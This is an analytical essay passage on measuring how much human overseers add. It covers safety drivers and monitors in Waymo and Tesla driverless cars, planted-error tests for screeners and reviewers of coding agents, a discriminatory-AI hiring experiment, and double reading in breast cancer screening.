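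The study covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020. More than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no contact in the simulation. The cars had 20 real contacts, and another 27 disengagements would have ended in contact according to the replay. In two of the real contacts the driver had already taken over, and the replay showed a somewhat worse impact without the takeover. The researchers moved those two to the simulated column, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts:

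| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Most of these 47 crashes were minor. The researchers expected no injury in 30 of them. Airbags deployed, or would have, in eight, and none of the 47 reached the two highest severity grades.

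### How many contacts the safety drivers prevented

The safety drivers avoided 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%. Dividing 29 by 47 gives 62%, but Schwall and colleagues don't claim that this is the share of crashes the drivers prevented. The 29 include the two contacts that the drivers only made milder, and the 47 include a September 2020 collision in which another car ran into the back of a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat.

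The safety drivers' marginal contribution was to reduce contacts from 46 to 19 over 6.1 million miles, or from about 7.5 per million miles to 3.1. They prevented one contact for roughly every 226,000 miles they spent watching the road. If 29 contacts were less than 0.1% of the disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Counting each disengagement as a prevented contact would therefore overstate the number prevented by a factor of more than 1,000.

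The 59% average also combines very different rates for different types of contact. Of the 25 sideswipes and contacts between crossing or turning vehicles, 23 happened only in the simulation. Of the 16 rear-end contacts, 14 really happened, most of them because somebody drove into the back of a stopped or slow-moving Waymo. A safety driver waiting at a red light can do little about the car behind. Safety drivers' catch rate therefore depends on which dangers the software leaves for them, and it would change if the software got better at junctions.

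All of these numbers depend on the simulation, and one weakness is that its road users always react to a given situation in the same way, so each situation produces either a contact or none. Real people vary, because some of them are looking at their phones. If each of the 29,000 or more takeovers that looked harmless had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a contact, that would add about 29 expected contacts, roughly doubling the number that the drivers prevented, and the simulation would show none of them. The simulation could also overcount, since some of its contacts might not have happened. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and suggest giving each outcome a probability in future.

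The replay also depends on assumptions about how particular people would have reacted. In the one head-on case, a vehicle was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The researchers had assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to react, which seems reasonable for someone driving in the wrong direction. If the researchers had assumed an alert driver, there might have been no crash for the safety driver to prevent.

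Waymo owns the models of human reactions, so outsiders can't rerun the study with different assumptions. Waymo calibrated the models on data from real collisions and near-collisions, but it had a commercial reason to want few simulated contacts, because each one is a crash that its software would have failed to avoid. If the models overestimate how well other people react, the study overstates how safe the software was and understates how useful the safety drivers were.

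The study does not count the contacts that takeovers caused, so it estimates the catches in the earlier formula but leaves out the false interventions. If three of the 19 real contacts happened only because a driver took over, the net number prevented would be 24 out of 43, or 56%. Takeovers probably caused few contacts, since most of the real ones were rear-end collisions of the kind described above. The researchers replayed takeovers to see what they had prevented, but did not report how many real contacts the software would have avoided if left alone.

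Waymo picked safety drivers with good driving records, trained them, and monitored them for drowsiness, so a company that puts people in the seat without these steps should expect a smaller benefit. The study is good evidence that attentive safety drivers prevented minor and moderate contacts in 2019, but 6.1 million miles were too few to measure severe crashes, so it doesn't show whether the drivers saved any lives.

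### Crashes that follow a takeover

Sometimes the driver takes over and the car crashes anyway. Whoever compiles the crash data must then decide whether to count the crash against the software or the driver, usually by applying a time window. Under the crash-reporting order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator, companies must count the automated system as involved if it was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

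The choice of window can greatly change the results. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts NHTSA's finding that small rounding errors had made the system shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. A two-second window could have failed to attribute the crash to the software, even though the software caused it. Even Google's trained drivers, who took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to an alert, would have had less than two seconds left to steer or brake.

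A long window causes the opposite problem. Suppose a safety driver takes over for no good reason, drives for 20 seconds, and hits a parked car. With a 30-second window, this counts as a crash involving the automated system, even though the software would have driven past the car. The driver's unnecessary takeover then makes the software look worse and may make the driver look more necessary.

Changing the length of the window can't fix this, because a window measures how much time passed, not what caused the crash. Replaying the software from the moment of takeover would give a better answer for both cars. In a replay with no takeover, Pony.ai's car would still crash, and the other car would probably drive on safely. Researchers need the company's software and sensor data to run the replay, and the public crash reports don't include them.

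### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Another approach is to compare a service before and after it removes its overseers. Tesla's taxi service in Austin, Texas, looks like a natural experiment. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) says the service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors. TechSpot reported that the monitors sat in the passenger seat with a kill switch. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began running some cars without monitors.

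Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, gives the best count for late 2026 in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, using the reports to NHTSA. It lists 43 crashes since July 2025, 19 with a monitor in the car and 24 without. The driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles through September. For the earlier period, Fortune (2026) gives about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025 and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January, with 14 crashes. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, attributes the resulting estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles to the news site Electrek.

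| | With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | Without monitors, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | About 800,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| Miles per crash | About 57,000 | About 83,000 |

In these figures, the cars crashed less often after the monitors left. But there were so few crashes that chance alone could explain the difference, and much else changed between the two periods, so the figures don't show that the monitors caused crashes.

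The cars also changed. The five crashes in December 2025 and January 2026 all involved the Model Y, an ordinary car with a steering wheel. In September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel in its driverless version (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). By mid-November Cybercabs had crashed eight times, four times driverless and four times supervised. All four driverless crashes were in Austin, while the supervised ones were spread over Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa. The supervised Cybercabs also have steering wheels and brake pedals. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, adds that Tesla once kept the driverless Cybercabs off the road after 11 p.m. and now runs its taxis around the clock.

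Tesla also chose which cars would lose their monitors, and when. A sensible company would start with its best software on its easiest routes. If Tesla did this, the driverless cars would have had fewer crashes than the monitored ones even if the monitors had been very good at preventing crashes.

The mileage figures are too rough to correct for any of this. The 800,000 miles are paid miles, which may exclude driving between passengers, and the count stops in January. Five more crashes with monitors have since been added to the total, with no matching mileage. On 22 July Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). Motorhead counted three driverless crashes in May and three in June, which Tesla evidently didn't consider notable.

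If the July and September mileages are both right, the driverless cars drove about 1.6 million miles in ten weeks. They had nine crashes from May to July and 15 in August and September, which Motorhead describes as a surge. But the distance per crash would have risen from roughly 42,000 miles to 107,000. The cars may have improved quickly, or the two mileage figures may measure different things. Either way, the crash rate without monitors seems to have changed by more than the difference between the two columns of the table.

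We also don't know how often Tesla's monitors stepped in. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* says that the monitors prevented "an unknown number of crashes", and without California test miles there are no disengagement reports. Even a full list of interventions would have to be replayed in simulation, as Waymo's was, to estimate how many crashes the monitors prevented.

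The driverless cars also still have a kind of overseer. Tesla's remote operators can steer, brake and accelerate from a distance, and Motorhead found five crashes that happened while one of them was driving, three of them since 22 January. Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. In two, the remote operator was listed only in the written description, not in the field for the driver or operator. Anyone who sorted the data by those fields would blame the software for crashes that happened while a person was driving. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another driverless taxi company.

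Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only after a crash, so a remote operator who freed a hundred cars without one would not appear in them. In four of the five cases, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took control. Without the operator, it would probably have stayed where it was, perhaps blocking traffic. The operator's marginal contribution in those cases is the harm of a stuck car minus the harm of the collision, and some of the collisions were with poles and dumpsters. To find the average contribution, we would also need data on all the remote takeovers that went well.

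A usable comparison would need monthly mileage for cars with and without monitors, driven in the same areas at the same hours with the same software, and a record of every intervention by a monitor or remote operator. Tesla could get a much better answer by randomly assigning monitors to cars for a few months, though it would have to keep monitors in cars that it already considers safe without them.

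### Waymo without safety drivers

Waymo has by far the largest record of driving with nobody at the wheel, and reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026. Over that distance it had 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers (0.67 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Waymo adjusted its human-driver benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, left out freeways, and allowed for the roughly 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It concedes that no perfect comparison exists, but errors in the benchmark would be hard put to account for the gap. There is little reason to doubt that these cars have fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same kinds of street.

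Measuring how much safety a safety driver adds requires a different comparison, between these cars and the same cars with somebody ready to take over. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. If safety drivers would have cut the total to 100, their absence led to about 0.3 more injury crashes per million miles. If there would have been 182 crashes even with safety drivers, they would have added no safety. If their own mistakes would have raised the total to 200, removing them made the cars safer. Waymo's driverless record would be the same in all three cases.

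The record sets an upper limit on how many crashes safety drivers could prevent. They can't prevent more crashes than would happen without them, so at best they would prevent one injury crash for every 1.5 million miles of watching. If they caused injury crashes more often than that, they would do net harm even if they caught every software mistake.

Safety drivers would probably have prevented well under 59% of the 182 injury crashes, though nobody has measured their catch rate on today's software. The earlier study's 59%, which would mean about 107 crashes prevented, came from 2019 software and mostly harmless contacts, and the remaining crashes are of a different kind. Crashes between vehicles at junctions are down 96% against the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes are down only 48% and now make up 88 of the 182, or nearly half. In 2019 safety drivers prevented hardly any rear-end contacts.

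Companies have the data to measure how many crashes their safety drivers prevent. A little over half of the 9 million test miles in California's last annual report were driven with a safety driver in the car. Companies could replay each takeover from those miles as Waymo did for its 2019 driving, using current software and a range of possible human reactions. The 2026 regulations don't require companies to do this or to publish the results.

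## Catch rates measured with known errors

An overseer's log lists the errors they corrected, but not the ones they missed. A loan officer who corrected 12 wrong decisions last month had a catch rate of 80% if the software made 15 errors and 10% if it made 120, but the log would look the same in both cases. Calculating the catch rate requires a list of errors that doesn't depend on what the officer noticed. A colleague could reread the files to look for missed errors, but may overlook the same subtle ones, which would make the estimated catch rate too high.

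A bank can avoid this problem by planting errors itself. Suppose it hides 40 wrong decisions among the officer's normal files, and the officer corrects 12 of them in time. The estimated catch rate is the number caught, k, divided by the number planted, n:

ĉ = k/n = 12/40 = 30%

With only 40 errors, luck could have moved this figure a long way. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range of catch rates that fit the result:

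[ĉ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(ĉ(1 − ĉ)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and the interval runs from 18% to 45%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives 17% to 47%. The bank would have to plant about 320 errors to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

An interval this wide can leave it unclear whether the officer prevents more errors than they add. If the software is wrong 1% of the time and the officer wrongly changes 0.2% of correct decisions, the officer's net effect over 100,000 decisions could be anything from 256 fewer errors to 17 more. The uncertainty is larger if several officers shared the 40 files and some are much better than others, because the formula treats every planted error as an independent test. To calculate the net effect, the bank also has to count how many correct files the officer changes.

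### False threats on airport X-rays

Many countries require airports to test their X-ray screeners with planted errors. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and if the screener flags the bag, the system reveals that the threat was fake. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. The job resembles an overseer's because a dangerous bag goes through unless the screener stops it, although a screener does not check a machine's decisions.

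*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the false threats. It cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. These rates are among the highest for any kind of overseer in this literature, but they don't measure how often the same screeners stopped harmless bags.

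### Advice from a discriminatory AI

Discrimination is harder to plant, because a single hiring decision rarely shows it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, worked around this by building two kinds of AI system, one of which discriminated by design. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for jobs and loans. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to pay back.

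The researchers then trained models to use personal details to predict who would do well. The "generic" models, which could use gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models could use only age, education, income and an interview score.

That summer, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair model, and 477 to receive advice from a generic one. The advice was a grade for each applicant, broken down by characteristic. The researchers told participants that the generic model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they picked had done more sums or paid back more money.

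Participants followed the fair and discriminatory models equally often, so their overrides did not filter out the discrimination. They also overrode much of the advice. Even when the model put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

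The advice still influenced participants. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair model's advice removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. Participants who received the generic model's advice favoured men and also disadvantaged Italian applicants.

Before they began, 60% of participants said they preferred German applicants, and people in each country tended to prefer their own nationality. A fair model could shift the average decision, but these stated preferences affected participants' choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic model or none.

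EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that "human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination". That seems right for the experiment's conditions, but participants had little reason to prevent discrimination. They earned nothing for being fair, and most would have earned more by always following the advice, even from the generic model. A real bank or employer might not get better results, though, because professionals said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

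### A fault in child-welfare scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the known errors were accidental. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rated each case's risk from 1 to 20 and labelled the riskiest cases as mandatory to investigate, though workers could decline with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families.

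*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores on the workers' screens with scores recalculated from the correct data. Workers overrode the label and did not investigate in 43% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all cases labelled mandatory.

Workers compensated better for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

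A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, though a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child. Most of the miscalculations were small. The workers may not have noticed any errors at all, because workers who ignored the score and listened carefully to the caller would produce the same pattern, with the same result for the child.

People in both studies often departed from the advice. The call workers did so more often when the advice was wrong, but the hiring and lending professionals did not.

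The difference is most likely due to what each group could check. Call workers heard the call and could open the same records that the tool had misread, so they could notice when a score made no sense for a family with a long history in the files. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. The professionals saw only a short list of characteristics, all of which the generic model had already used, so they had no other evidence to check its grade against.

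The errors also differed. A faulty query makes some scores wrong and leaves others right, so checking each case closely helps. A discriminatory model biases every comparison between a man and a woman in the same direction, and the overseer may share its preference. The call workers were also dealing with real children, while the professionals had a few euros at stake. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

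A good catch rate in one job is therefore weak evidence about the catch rate in another. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that the law should require randomised trials of human oversight for each high-risk use, but Article 14 of the Act does not require them.

### How well people review AI agents

Companies now depend on human review for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed systems relied mainly on human evaluation. Researchers have begun to measure how well human review works.

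In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people each used the agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

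| Silent defects | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28 of 71 | 39% |
| First round of three tasks | 10 of 36 | 28% |
| Second round, after participants saw their first results | 18 of 35 | 51% |
| Straight after a task with a visible failure | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 1 of 11 | 9% |

The last row suggests that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly, but it is based on one catch in 11, which has a 95% interval of about 2% to 38%. Programming experience helped. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

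On 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers how well they are doing is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. When people used a new display for checking an agent's work, they found errors faster and became more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

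Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include the success of human review in a formula for the accuracy of an agent and its reviewers together:

Combined accuracy = (share accepted without review × accuracy of those cases) + (share reviewed × share of reviewed cases that end up right)

Chatrath and colleagues applied their method to 750 questions about patients' medical records. The agent gives its confidence in each answer, and the less confident answers go to a clinician. They say an organisation can either measure how often review succeeds or assume a figure, and in this case study they assume 90%. Without review, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were each right about 73% of the time. To reach a target of 76% with statistical confidence, clinicians had to review 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's.

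Because the 90% is an assumption, they recommend also reporting the lowest review success at which the agent would still meet the target. We can calculate this from their results. With 90% review success, the lower confidence limit for Sonnet 5 is 82.6%, which is 6.6 points above the target. Each point of review success adds 0.296 points to combined accuracy, so review success could fall by about 22 points, to 68%. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 81%. If clinicians got 75% of the reviewed cases right, Sonnet 5 would meet the target but GPT-5.4 would not.

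Review success differs from the catch rate because it includes cases the agent had already got right. A reviewer who approved everything would have a catch rate of zero but still have some review success.

### What raises or lowers the catch rate

**Rare errors.** The experiment by Wolfe and colleagues on rare targets also had a condition with targets in 10% of the images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a miss rate of 16% for that condition, compared with 7% for common targets and 30% for the rarest.

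Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 healthy ones, under invented names, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic.

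The laboratory session had a different number of cancers, and the radiologists also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed to be real. But people may search harder when they know somebody will mark their answers, so some of the 18-point gap could come from being tested.

In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it is a particular worry for safety drivers, who may watch the road for hours with nothing to do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a similar problem in people who approve AI agents' actions, as repeated requests wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex. This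 is plausible, but measuring it would require planting errors across whole shifts and months of work, and most experiments last an hour or two.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to search each X-ray image for a gun or knife. Those given ten seconds detected the weapons more accurately. Real checkpoints allow an average of three to five seconds per image, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. The comparison is rough because professional screeners have far more practice and the novices had to uncover each image piece by piece with a mouse.

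In the coding study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of that difference is probably time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so giving every reviewer five more minutes might help less than these figures suggest.

The best-known evidence that relying on a machine wears down skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of six percentage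 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall may have other causes, because the study compared two periods and did not randomise exposure to AI. Critics pointed out that the centres' total number of colonoscopies rose sharply, to 1,382 in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find, so the study measured a detection rate and not a catch rate. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the machine to flag adenomas. Either a lost skill or this habit would make an overseer less likely to catch a machine's mistake when it gives no alert.

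### Whether planted errors give a fair test

A planted error may be easier to find than a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the airport images were. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, for example because the threat appeared to pass through another object or because no terrorist would leave a gun on top of a small purse. They rated 65% of the images with threats on loose items in a tray as unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with threats inside bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the test probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch.

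The figures also limit how much the obvious fakes could have raised the catch rate. If the screeners caught every unrealistic image, then all their misses, 12% of the total, were among the other 66% of images, and they caught 82% of those. The obvious fakes therefore add at most about six percentage points to the overall catch rate of 88%. Neither rate measures how well screeners would detect a bomb unlike any in the image library, or one hidden by somebody who knows how they search.

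The catch rate can depend heavily on which errors are chosen. In the coding study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another, so a company that chose its own test could greatly raise or lower its catch rate. A fairer test would use errors the system has actually made, in the proportions in which they occur. Even then, it would leave out errors that nobody has found, which are probably the hardest to catch, so a catch rate from planted errors is more likely to be too high than too low.

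An inflated catch rate can still be used to tell better screeners from weaker ones, because screeners who do better with the false threat images also do better in a separate certification test. But the net number of errors an overseer prevents depends on the actual catch rate, which can't be worked out from a ranking.

Planting errors may also put reviewers on alert. The mammogram study suggests that secrecy can largely prevent this, since none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case, and they caught 70% of the cancers in the clinic compared with 88% in the laboratory. But Evans and colleagues had to plant cases very slowly to keep cancers rare. They planted only 50 cancers, so the 95% interval for the 70% catch rate is 56% to 81%. Planting 320 at the same pace would take almost five years.

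Planting errors more often changes the performance it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers added 50 planted trials and told the students after each one where the T had been, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms. An employer who plants errors all year is therefore measuring overseers whom the planting keeps alert. That is a fair measure if the planting continues, but the catch rate may fall if the employer stops planting errors once an inspector has gone.

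The improvement was also narrow. In a further experiment, the students searched for either a T or an O, and some of them had only one of the two letters in their planted trials. Those students improved only at finding that letter. Similarly, a loan officer whose employer plants only misread incomes might catch more of those errors but miss as many others as before.

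## What a second reader adds in cancer screening

Planted errors are artificial, and employers can use only a few at a time. Breast screening offers millions of real cases. In many countries two people examine every mammogram, and doctors later learn about many of the cancers both missed.

The second reader oversees another person's work. Some programmes make the second reading compulsory. Germany's requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In other programmes a second reading is standard practice, and European guidelines suggest it.

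### How double reading works

Each reader looks at the images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If neither sees anything suspicious, she has no further tests until the next screening round. If they disagree, some programmes ask a third reader or a group to decide, which is called arbitration. Others hold a consensus meeting, or recall every woman whom either reader flags. *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules in Sweden, England and Norway. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) describes screening in a region of the Netherlands.

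| Programme | One reader flags the scan | Both readers flag it | Can the second reader see the first decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | A third reader or a group decides | Recall, though some centres arbitrate these too | At most centres |
| Stockholm, Sweden | Consensus meeting | Consensus meeting | At few centres |
| Norway | Consensus meeting | Consensus meeting | No |
| Southern Netherlands | Recall | Recall | No |

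Seeing that the first reader recalled a woman makes the second reader more likely to recall her too. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision, and 69.8% of the time if the software hid it. When the first reader had cleared the scan, the second reader flagged it 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers seem to have copied some recalls, but there is no sign that they copied all-clears.

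In England, a second reader who copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman prevents her case from going to arbitration, where somebody might have noticed that she was healthy. Centres recalled 4.16% of women when the second reader could see the first decision and 3.96% when they couldn't, and found about the same share of cancers either way. But the first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid their decisions. The second reader decides later and so can't have influenced the first, which means these centres probably differed in other ways too.

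Hiding the first reader's decision from the second had a larger effect in the Netherlands, where no arbitrator reviewed disagreements before a recall. Cooper and colleagues cite a study there by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in which the programme caught 83.1% of cancers when second readers worked blind and 75.5% when they could see the first reader's decision. Blind reading also produced slightly more false alarms.

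### Why two readers miss the same cancers

Suppose each reader catches 80% of cancers. If their misses were unrelated, the second reader would catch 80% of the cancers the first missed, and together they would catch 96%. But some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose 75 of every 100 cancers are so obvious that every reader finds them, and the other 25 are so faint that each reader has only a 20% chance of finding each one. A reader working alone still finds 80, the 75 obvious cancers and five faint ones. The 20 they miss are all faint, so the second reader finds only four of those, and the pair catches 84%.

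If m is the chance that a reader misses a particular cancer, and the two readers are equally skilled and don't influence each other, then:

Share of cancers that both miss = (average of m)² + variance of m

In the example, both readers miss a cancer with probability 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16. The variance, 0.12 here, is zero only if every cancer is equally hard to find, in which case the pair would catch 96%. The readers' errors can overlap even if they don't copy each other or share any bias.

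In England, the two readers miss many of the same cancers. Among the 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first decision, screening found 3,355 cancers, and another 768 were found within three years. Of these 4,123 cancers, the first reader flagged 3,066 that screening confirmed (74%), and the second reader flagged 3,226 (78%). If their misses were unrelated, the pair would have found 94% of the cancers, but they found 81%. The true overlap in misses would be a little smaller if the 768 include women whom one reader flagged and the arbitrators sent home.

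These figures also show why agreement between two checkers is poor evidence that they are catching everything. Both readers flagged 2,937 of the cancers, the first reader alone flagged 129, and the second reader alone flagged 289. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some twice, and the same method estimates how many cancers both readers missed:

Missed by both = (only the first reader × only the second reader) / both = (129 × 289) / 2,937 ≈ 13

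Follow-up found 768 cancers. Many of them were probably invisible or absent at the time of the scan, but even if nine in ten were, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about six. The method fails here because it assumes that one reader's misses are unrelated to the other's.

Programmes could try to pair readers who miss different cancers. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues used records of 3.6 million examinations to test six ways of pairing readers, based on how many cancers they found and how many scans they flagged. None did significantly better than random pairing. However, two readers with the same detection rate may miss different cancers, and identifying those differences would require several readers to examine the same scans.

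An AI system might share fewer of a radiologist's mistakes than a second radiologist would. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a test of an AI system on old scans, including 305 from women whose cancers were found only after two radiologists or a consensus meeting had cleared them. The system gave its highest risk score to 122 of these scans (40%) and to about 9% of the scans from women without cancer. It could therefore flag some of the cancers that people had missed, but recalling everyone with that score would include about one in 11 women without cancer.

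### Extra cancers and extra recalls

The second reader's added detection is the number of cancers found only because of that reader. Against it stand the added recalls of healthy women, who have to return for tests they didn't need. The Dutch rule makes both easy to count, because the two readers worked blind and every woman whom either of them flagged went to hospital. Coolen and colleagues counted them for 99,013 screenings between July 2013 and January 2015:

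| | First reader alone | Both readers | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 3,540 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 | 82 |
| Healthy women recalled | 2,312 | 2,842 | 530 |

These numbers give the rates used in the earlier formula. The first reader missed 250 cancers, counting those that appeared within about two years and six that a separate check picked up. The second reader found 82 of them, a catch rate of 33%. The first reader detected 71% of cancers, so a test of the second reader on ordinary cancers might have suggested a catch rate about twice as high as their actual rate on cancers the first reader had missed. The second reader also recalled 0.55% of the healthy women whom the first reader had cleared.

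The second reader prevented 82 errors and created 530, which would be a net harm if a missed cancer and a false recall were equally harmful. The second reader does good overall if missing a cancer is at least 6.5 times as harmful as recalling a healthy woman. That seems very likely, since 422 of the 612 extra recalls needed only more imaging. It is not quite certain, because the extra cancers the second reader found were less dangerous than average. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

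A radiologist takes 33 to 48 seconds on average to read a digital mammogram, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). At that speed, the second reader in the Dutch study would have spent 11 to 16 hours reading for each extra cancer found.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of records for 805,206 women in England. The first reader would have recalled 4.76% of them. One or both readers flagged 6.19%, but arbitration reduced the share recalled to 4.08%. The second reader alone flagged 627 of the 7,055 cancers found. Compared with recalling everyone the first reader flagged, the English system found these additional cancers and recalled about 6,000 fewer healthy women.

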